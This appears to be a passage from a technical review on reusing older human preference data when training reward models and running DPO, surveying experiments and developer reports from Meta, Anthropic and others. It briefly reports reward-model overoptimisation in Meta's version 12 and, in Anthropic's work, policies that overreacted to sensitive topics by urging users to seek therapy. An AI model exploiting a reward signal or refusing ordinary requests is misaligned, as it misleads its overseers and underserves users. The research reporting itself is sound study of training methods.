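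Combining reward models may still be worth trying for a developer who has deleted the old comparisons but kept the models. Policy training takes more compute if every old model scores every response, but averaging the models' parameters into a single model avoids this.

### Old data and external data

Researchers studying DPO often ask whether a model learns more from its own responses or from "off-policy" ones. Responses saved from earlier versions of a model count as off-policy, but the off-policy responses in these experiments mostly come from other developers' models.

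| | Typical old log | External data in most experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the responses | Earlier versions of the same model | One large model or a pool of unrelated models |
| Quality, compared with the current model | Usually lower | Often higher |
| Similarity to the current model's responses | Often fairly close | Often distant |
| Who judged them | Earlier raters, under earlier guidelines | The same automated judge as for the new pairs |

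Many of these experiments use UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 prompts with responses from models ranging from GPT-4 to open 7-billion-parameter models. Researchers usually relabel these responses with the same judge that labels the new responses. This removes preference drift, as having current raters judge old pairs again would.

### Mixing a model's own responses with external ones

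In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models with DPO on pairs of the model's own responses, on external pairs, or on an equal mix of both, keeping the total number of pairs the same. *InCo-DPO* instead mixes the two sources within each response. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, generates the first two to eight tokens, and the model being trained generates the rest.

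Both studies used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an automated judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length. The first four rows come from Li and Khashabi and the last three from *InCo-DPO*.

| Model and source of prompts | Before DPO | External only | Own only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
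| Tülu 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 22.6% | 46.9% | 48.1% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, UltraFeedback | 47.9% | 65.8% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, HelpSteer2 | 47.9% | 53.0% | 56.7% | 64.0% |

Mixing data sources beat using a single source in every row of Li and Khashabi's results table. They report an average gain of 6.03 points, but that figure is for Tülu 3 alone. For Llama 3.1, the average gain was 3.0 points.

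In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mixed sources within each pair, combining one of the model's own responses with an external one. They trained Tülu 3 8B on 30,000 pairs, taking external responses from a pool of open models and using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Training on these mixed pairs scored an average of 1.38 points higher than training on purely external pairs and 2.56 points higher than training on pairs of the model's own responses.

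Only Li and Khashabi's experiment closely resembles adding a log of old preference data to a new batch. The other two methods create pairs that nobody has judged before, so a developer who applied them to old responses would have to get every pair labeled. Li and Khashabi's test is stricter in one respect, because each external pair replaced one of the model's own, whereas a developer would add old pairs without removing new ones.

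The gains depended on the kind of task. For Llama 3.1, DPO on the model's own responses beat DPO on external ones by 5.7 points on maths prompts and 7.0 on coding prompts, but scored 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on personal recommendations. Old comparisons may likewise stay useful longer for open-ended writing than for maths, though no experiment has tested this with a real log of old preference data.

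The gains may occur because external responses are more varied. Li and Khashabi tried to get the same variety from the model itself, by sampling more randomly or by asking for a different answer each time. The win rate was between 21.4% and 26.9%, compared with 29.4% for the mixture, because the extra variety came with worse answers. Old logs can add variety in much the same way, so they may also bring worse answers.

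They also tested four criteria for selecting part of UltraFeedback: the quality of the two responses, their probability under the current model, the gap in quality between them, and how much their content differed. Selecting by quality worked best for every fraction from 10% to 40%, but not for 50%. Mixing the best 40% of the external pairs with an equal number of the model's own pairs worked better than the plain mixture. For DPO, a developer may therefore do better to keep old comparisons between good responses than comparisons between responses the new model is most likely to write, which importance weights favour.

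### Which data to use first

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, gave three models two rounds of DPO each, in every possible order. The external responses came from UltraFeedback, and a small preference model called PairRM labelled all the pairs. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the second round:

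| First round, then second round | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| External, then external | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| External, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then external | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3 improved most when trained on its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only been trained to imitate example answers, needed external responses first and then gained most from its own. Phi-2, the weakest of the three, barely improved whichever order the two kinds of responses came in.

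Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. In the first, the model's answers are still poor, so it learns little from comparing them with each other and needs varied examples from elsewhere. In the second, its answers are good enough that it benefits more from fine distinctions between them. To identify a model's stage, they use the preference model to compare its responses with external responses to the same prompts. If the model's own responses win more than half the time, the next round should use them. (The printed formula reverses the two counts.) At the start, Llama 3's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After one round of training on external data, Zephyr's share rose to 66%.

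This test correctly identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases across five models, although several of the differences were under two points. A developer can apply it to old preference data by having raters compare the old responses with new ones. Raters will usually prefer the new model's responses, which means the test will usually favor using fresh data.

A switch to a new base model is probably the exception. Before any preference training, the new model may write worse answers than the last version of the old one. Zephyr's results suggest training on the old data first and on the new model's responses afterwards. But the variety of the old data matters in that first stage. When Sun and colleagues started Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3 alone, its win rate rose by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback's mix of models, even though Llama's responses were better. In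 the second round, Llama's pairs helped more, raising the win rate by 8.6 points compared with 3.0 for UltraFeedback. Data from several earlier models may therefore be a better start than the last batch alone.

### Learning from pairs of weaker responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, come closest to testing DPO on old preference data. They removed every response in UltraFeedback written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, which left comparisons between responses from weaker models of an earlier generation. They then trained one model with DPO on the remaining pairs and another with supervised fine-tuning to imitate the chosen responses. They report each model's average score over eight benchmarks.

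| Model | Before training | Imitating the chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The chosen responses were poor examples to copy, but the stronger models still learned from the difference between them and the rejected ones, which Geng and colleagues call the delta. In another test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, and its score rose by 0.4 points. When they reversed the preference, the score fell by 0.7 points, so the gain came from which answers were preferred and not from DPO training in general.

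A result in Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain how this works. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and suppose the two responses in a pair are independent. Response $a$ then beats $b$ in the data in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and loses in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's implied rewards reproduce these odds for every pair, which gives

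$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose that 40% of the chosen responses in an old log check their arithmetic, compared with 20% of the rejected ones, and that the new model already checks its arithmetic 60% of the time. If nothing else distinguishes the responses and $\beta=1$, training on these preferences multiplies the new model's odds of checking by 2.67, from 1.5 to 4. The model then checks 80% of the time, more often than any response source in the log. Training it to imitate the chosen responses would instead lower that rate towards 40%.

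The formula also shows a risk, because training keeps pushing the model in the same direction however far it has already moved. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to prefer responses with three bold section headings to responses with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings to 81.1, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. The short pairs in the length example would have the same effect on length. Old pairs are therefore safer for qualities that people always want more of, such as correct arithmetic, than for those with an ideal amount, such as length or caution.

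Geng and colleagues also tested the idea at full scale. The developers of Tülu 3 had built its preference data from the responses of strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues instead paired responses from Qwen 2.5 3B with responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and always labelled the 3B model's response as better. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter starting model on these pairs, and it matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks. The follow-up *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) similarly reports that, for mathematical reasoning, DPO on a weaker model's pairs worked about as well as DPO on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

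### How good the old responses have to be

Geng et al. conclude that the chosen responses only need to be not much worse than those of the model being trained, and that above that level the size of the gap between chosen and rejected responses matters most. Pan et al. reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained Tülu 3 8B on UltraFeedback prompts with responses in five grades of quality. When the worst response was always the rejected one, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Changing the gap but keeping the same chosen responses moved the win rate by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. He et al. also found that quality had a large effect. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 on a scale from 0 to 9 gave results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less.

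The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Training on even the weakest UltraFeedback pairs in Pan and colleagues' study doubled the model's win rate, from 12.7% to 25.8%, so poor responses still helped, though less than good ones. The studies also measure different things. AlpacaEval relies on a judge's opinion of whole answers, and the quality of the chosen responses can directly affect the style of those answers, while most of Geng and colleagues' benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and other specific skills.

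But weak pairs can do harm. On prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, Pan and colleagues' weakest pairs raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 2.5 points but cut the score on a test of following instructions from 74.3 to 66.5. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), pairs from two search models with 7 and 3 billion parameters lowered the stronger Qwen3-8B's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points. Only 18% to 24% of the pairs in that study could be ranked by comparing the responses with correct answers, mostly because both responses were wrong. An old log of difficult questions may also contain many such pairs, and a human choice between two wrong answers can reflect little more than style.

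### Pairing old responses with new ones

A developer could also build new pairs with the old winners as the chosen responses and the new model's own responses as the rejected ones. This is a bad idea. If the rejected responses come from the reference model, then $\pi_l=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and with $\beta=1$ the formula gives $\pi_w$ as the trained policy. In the arithmetic example, the new model would go from checking its work 60% of the time to 40%, the same rate as in the old winners.

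Pan and colleagues confirmed that this kind of training is close to imitation. When they fixed the chosen responses and took the rejected ones from the model itself, the win rate was 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Such training is useful if the chosen responses are excellent. If they come from an older, weaker model, it would probably do the same kind of damage as Geng and colleagues' fine-tuning on weak responses, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by almost eight points.

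Reversing the roles so that the new response always wins causes a different problem. He and colleagues kept their mixture of the model's own responses and external ones, but made the same source win every pair. The average score on three benchmarks fell from 29.39 to 23.37 when the model's own responses always won, and to 15.88 when the external ones did. They suspect that the model learned to recognise where a response came from instead of what made it better.

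Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how easily this happens. Suppose one model writes every chosen response and another every rejected one, and let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of their responses with some feature, such as bullet points. Someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label correctly with probability

$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

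If the first model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the second 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time, even if raters don't care about bullet points. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference between them stays the same.

In experiments by Curci and colleagues, this problem largely cancelled the benefit of delta learning. DPO on responses from many models, ranked by a judge, raised OLMo2-1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. When they used responses from a single pair of models and always labelled the larger model's response as preferred, the average score instead fell by 0.14 points. Adding more models recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained, even without a judge. Geng and colleagues used the same kind of label, and it remains unclear why they got such good results from a single pair.

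An ordinary preference log mostly avoids this problem. If the same old model wrote both responses in a pair, authorship can't reveal which one raters preferred, and a style predicts their preference only if they chose it more often. This is a good reason to keep the old pairs intact. If a developer wants to compare old responses with new ones, for example to measure progress, raters should judge every pair, and the data should include some pairs in which they preferred the old response.

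### Reward models and DPO

The results with reward models and DPO may differ partly because the two methods use responses differently. A reward model only learns to score responses, so a bad old response is useful because the model has to give low scores to similar ones later. In DPO, the logged responses also directly change what the policy is likely to write, so poor chosen responses can limit how much it improves. This would explain why Wolf and colleagues found almost no penalty for old comparisons while the DPO experiments found large effects of response quality. But nobody in these studies trained both methods on the same old log, and Wolf and colleagues' models were far smaller.

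The DPO experiments that used the model's own responses also depended on older preference data. Li and Khashabi, Sun and colleagues, and *InCo-DPO* all labelled the new responses with existing reward or preference models, which had been trained on earlier comparisons between other models' answers. A developer can use an old log in the same way by training a reward model on it, using that model to label pairs of the new model's responses, and running DPO on those pairs. The policy then learns from its own text even if the old responses were poor, but the labels are only as good as the reward model's judgement of the new responses.

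## What developers report about preference data from successive models

Developers of widely used models have trained on far more human preference data than any controlled experiment on reuse has, and some have published what they did with the older batches. These developers generally kept old comparisons for training reward models but were more selective about the data they used to train the policy. They rarely report how well the alternatives would have worked.

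### Four batches from Meta's social chat models

The fullest public record is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays characters for millions of users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta optimised the model for engagement, measured as breadth (how regularly people use the characters) and depth (how much they use them, if they do at all). The results may not carry over to other kinds of model, because what keeps people chatting may differ from what makes an assistant's answers good.

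Annotators compared responses in two settings. In static chats, they read an existing conversation and compared two candidates for the last reply. In interactive chats, they talked to a character themselves and compared two responses at every turn.

Whenever a new batch arrived, the team trained a reward model on all the data collected by then. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the annotators' choices in static chats, where random guessing would give 50%.

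| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

In interactive chats, the September model scored 60.8% on its own batch but 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3% on the next three, which is about the same as guessing. The December model scored between 63.1% and 66.9% on all four batches.

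Old data alone therefore predicted later choices poorly. The December model did about equally well on all the later batches, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the errors. The September model was as inaccurate on the October batch as on the December one, so its accuracy didn't show the gradual decline with age that an age discount is based on.

Accuracy on the September static chats stayed between 71.5% and 74.2% as the team added three more batches to the pool. The newer data didn't visibly hurt accuracy or improve it much, and Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct preference patterns.

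### What the four batches leave open

The team trained no model on the newest batch alone, so the table can't show whether the old batches helped with the new ones. If old comparisons helped a lot, accuracy on the newest batch would probably rise as the log grew. In static chats, it went from 72.5% to 72.1%, 72.5% and then 74.2%. Differences in the size or difficulty of the batches could explain this small gain or hide a larger one.

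It is also unclear whether the September model failed on later batches because of poor coverage, changed preferences or both. The responses came from a changing pool of models and from prompts that asked a model to rewrite a reply. The users' conversations and some of the questions that annotators answered also changed, and the annotators themselves may have changed.

A single model could fit all four batches when they were pooled, which seems to favour poor coverage over preference drift as the explanation. But a reward model with 70 billion parameters, like these, could learn to recognise which period a pair came from and apply that period's preferences, so good accuracy on every batch doesn't rule out some drift. If the training and test pairs shared characters or conversations, that could also account for part of the jump in accuracy after each new batch.

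Noisy labels make such comparisons harder to interpret. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, then compared reward models trained on these pairs with a baseline that was not. When tested against one randomly chosen label per pair, the baseline scored 59.0% and the best trained model of the same type scored 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, they scored 66.8% and 71.0%. A developer who tests an old reward model on a few hundred new pairs may therefore learn more by getting several judgements of each pair.

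### Stable guidelines and a failed version

Nie and colleagues think their batches were compatible because they changed the annotation guidelines as little as possible. This is plausible, but they had no comparable series of batches collected under changing guidelines to test it against.

The team changed its guidelines at least once. After version 12 used far too many emojis, it adjusted the guidelines and the data mix for later versions. Earlier annotators may have preferred some of the replies that the new guidelines discouraged. A bridging study, in which current annotators judge a sample of old pairs, would show how many.

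Version 12 also failed with users. On conversations from user traffic, the reward score favoured its responses over the previous version's 70.7% of the time. In a live test, however, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely moved, whereas version 11 had raised depth by 18.2%. On internal traffic the corresponding win rate was only 43.7%. (The main text presents the two win rates as results on two sources of conversations, but a figure caption attributes them to reward models trained on different traffic.)

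Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimisation. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and try to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%. Those limits come from eight public releases of one product, so other developers would need to find their own. The failure also shows that a reward model can be overoptimised even when new comparisons are added regularly.

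### Old conversations as prompts

A preference log also contains prompts, which a developer can reuse for reinforcement learning without the old choices. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on conversations with either the latest version of the model or earlier ones. In a live test, training on the recent conversations led to 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth than training on the older ones.

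In both cases the policy wrote new responses, so the difference came from the prompts. A chat prompt includes the old model's earlier replies, and policies tend to imitate the style of previous turns. In another experiment, the team removed emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so using them could not raise the reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concluded that the policy had picked up the habit from the conversations and amplified it.

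A developer may therefore want to use an old comparison to train the reward model but leave its conversation out of policy training. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* that unfamiliar responses affected reward model performance more than unfamiliar prompts did.

### Anthropic's mixture of old and new comparisons

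Developers pooled preference data from successive models in early work on language assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., April 2022) describes a cycle that Anthropic researchers repeated about once a week for five weeks. They used their best policies to collect new comparisons, mixed these with the existing ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture.

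Their helpfulness comparisons had three parts. The first 44,000 came from the model they started with. Another 52,000 came from a system that generated several responses, most often 16, and showed the one with the highest reward score. The last 22,000 came from the successive RLHF models.

Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled test of whether newer data helped. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 oldest comparisons and another on an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 from each of the log's three parts. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture, so replacing two thirds of the old comparisons with newer ones was worthwhile. Bai and colleagues didn't test replacing the remaining third as well. They also caution that the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the newer comparisons may have been better for reasons unrelated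 to the models.

The final reward model, trained on all three parts, predicted 74% of choices in the oldest part, 70% in the middle part and 67% in the newest. Bai and colleagues explain that as responses improve, it becomes harder to tell which of two is better. A developer who sees lower accuracy on new pairs should therefore check the accuracy of a reward model trained on such pairs before blaming the old data.

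To collect harmlessness data, the team had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful replies and choose the *more* harmful of two responses. Each choice moved the conversation in a worse direction, so after the first turn the data contained few excellent answers to harmful requests, such as explaining the problem and trying to change the person's mind. Collecting more data the same way would not have filled this gap. Some policies trained on this data overreacted to anything sensitive, for example by telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The team partly corrected this by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the *better* response in future.

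### Llama 2: weekly batches and public data

Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (2023) collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for Llama 2. They wanted new comparisons before each round of training because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" as the chat model's responses change. The average response grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last.

Llama 2's developers added each new batch of preference data to the old ones. As the number of annotators grew and they worked faster, the batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and the last seven contained 80% of the total. Weighting every comparison equally therefore favoured recent data. Pooling batches of equal size would not have this effect.

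The team also kept about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, which they had used to get started before their own data arrived. They acknowledge that their reward models only had to judge Llama 2's responses, but report no harm from including other models' responses, without giving figures. They suggest that this data could help the reward model generalise and make it harder for the policy to exploit. The training data for Meta's safety reward model included all of Anthropic's harmlessness data, which was a year old and compared responses from Anthropic's early models.

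The clearest evidence in *Llama 2* against relying on the newest data comes from rejection sampling, in which the developer generates several answers to each prompt and trains the policy to imitate the one with the highest reward score. The third RLHF version learned only from answers written by the second. It improved overall but got worse at some tasks, including writing rhyming poems. For later versions, the team added the best answers from all earlier ones, and it reports that this fixed the problem, again without figures. These data were answers to imitate, not human choices between two responses, so the result doesn't show that a reward model would forget in the same way.

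### Llama 3: all batches for the reward model, recent ones for DPO

A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024) reported that in each of six rounds, Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data available at the time but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches. The paper says in one passage that the team "primarily" used recent batches for DPO, and in another that they used only the latest ones for the various capabilities.

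Dubey and colleagues say they used recent batches for DPO because comparisons from the previous round's best models were closer to what the current policy would write. For training the reward model on all the preference data, they say only that they followed Llama 2. This division fits experiments on response quality, in which poor chosen responses limited what a policy learned from DPO. But Dubey and colleagues publish no comparison with DPO on all the data or with a reward model trained only on recent batches.

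Llama 3's developers also discarded pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal. In Llama 2's log, the share of near ties rose sharply over time, because two good responses are harder to separate. If the same happened with Llama 3, the filter removed proportionally more of the newest comparisons and shifted the reward model's training data towards older ones. Developers who filter by strength of preference can check for this by counting the records that remain from each batch.

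Nie and colleagues trained a social chat model starting from Llama 3.1, and included some of Llama 3.1's preference data in a short DPO stage to keep the model competitive on general benchmarks. Preference data from an earlier model can therefore help preserve abilities that new comparisons don't cover. They describe DPO as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems, and relied on reinforcement learning to raise engagement.

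### An open recipe that accumulates data

Researchers outside large companies can rarely afford new human judgements in every round. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a reward model once, on public preference datasets, and used it to label each new policy's responses. In each of three rounds, the policy generated several responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a pair for DPO.

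Dong and colleagues' algorithm trains each round of DPO on all the pairs collected so far. To save time, however, they continued from the previous round's policy instead of starting again. They write that this uses the same data in a different order and halves training time, and they saw no loss of performance. Training only on the new pairs in each round would explain the saving, because it would use 60,000 pairs in total, whereas starting again each time would use 20,000, 40,000 and then 60,000, or 120,000 in total. The policy would still learn from every batch, with the oldest first and the newest last.

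Their final 8-billion-parameter model had a length-adjusted win rate of 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 22.5% for ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. The result supports collecting responses from the current policy. It doesn't show whether to keep the earlier batches, because the team reports no run without them. The same reward model also labelled every batch, so the result doesn't cover cases where labelling standards drift between batches.

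### Keeping the comparisons or the reward model

A developer who changes to a new base model can keep the old reward model or train a new one on the old comparisons. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for retraining. They used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tülu 3 8B, with PPO, and measured its average score on nine tasks, which started at 54.1. Decent reward models from the same lineage as the policy raised the score to roughly 60, about the same as DPO on similar preference data, even though their accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%.

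Even some of the most accurate reward models often failed to improve the policy at all when they had started from a different model than the policy did. Some of these reward models came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tülu 3 and differs only in its later training. Performance also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, but starting from a different model had a stronger effect.

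Malik and colleagues recommend reusing the recipe for a good reward model instead of the trained model. A developer with a preference log would then keep the comparisons and train a new reward model, starting from a model in the new policy's lineage. This recommendation also weakens the case for averaging old reward models after a change of base model. Touvron and colleagues had a similar reason for starting Llama 2's reward models from versions of the chat model. They wanted the reward model to have the same information as the chat model, so that it would not reward invented facts. Neither group varied the age of the comparisons, so the lineage effect is not evidence about whether old choices are still valid.

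Lineage mattered much less when the reward model only had to choose the best of 16 responses. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy correlated with performance on this task at 0.87. An old reward model may therefore still be useful for selecting responses even if it is a poor target for reinforcement learning.

The Qwen team at Alibaba likewise reports in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) that reward-model benchmarks did not accurately predict how well a policy would do after reinforcement learning. The accuracy figures for Meta's four batches therefore show only that pooling produced reward models that predicted people's choices. A developer would have to train policies to find out whether pooling also produced the best policy.

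### What the published accounts leave out

None of these accounts describes weighting old human comparisons by density ratio or by age. One practical reason not to weight by density ratio is that the ratios can be large enough to leave almost no effective sample. Dong and colleagues note that, in Anthropic's 2022 training runs, the average ratio between the trained policy and its starting model exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

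None of the accounts describes a bridging study or compares a reward model trained on the whole log with one trained only on the newest human comparisons. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) has the same gap on a smaller scale. In a proof of concept on one task, its researchers asked people to have agents build towers, appended the second round of feedback to the first, and retrained the reward model.

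Much of this record is old for the field. Anthropic's account dates from 2022 and Meta's account of Llama 3 from 2024, and neither shows what those companies do with their current models. Even the 2026 report on Meta's social chat models covers only versions released up to April 2025.

A company that has kept its batches separate could make the missing comparison with some extra computing and no new human judgements. For the December batch in Meta's table, this would mean training one more reward model on that batch alone and testing it on the same pairs as the pooled model, which scored 74.2%. A lower score would show that the older comparisons helped, and a higher score would show that they reduced accuracy.
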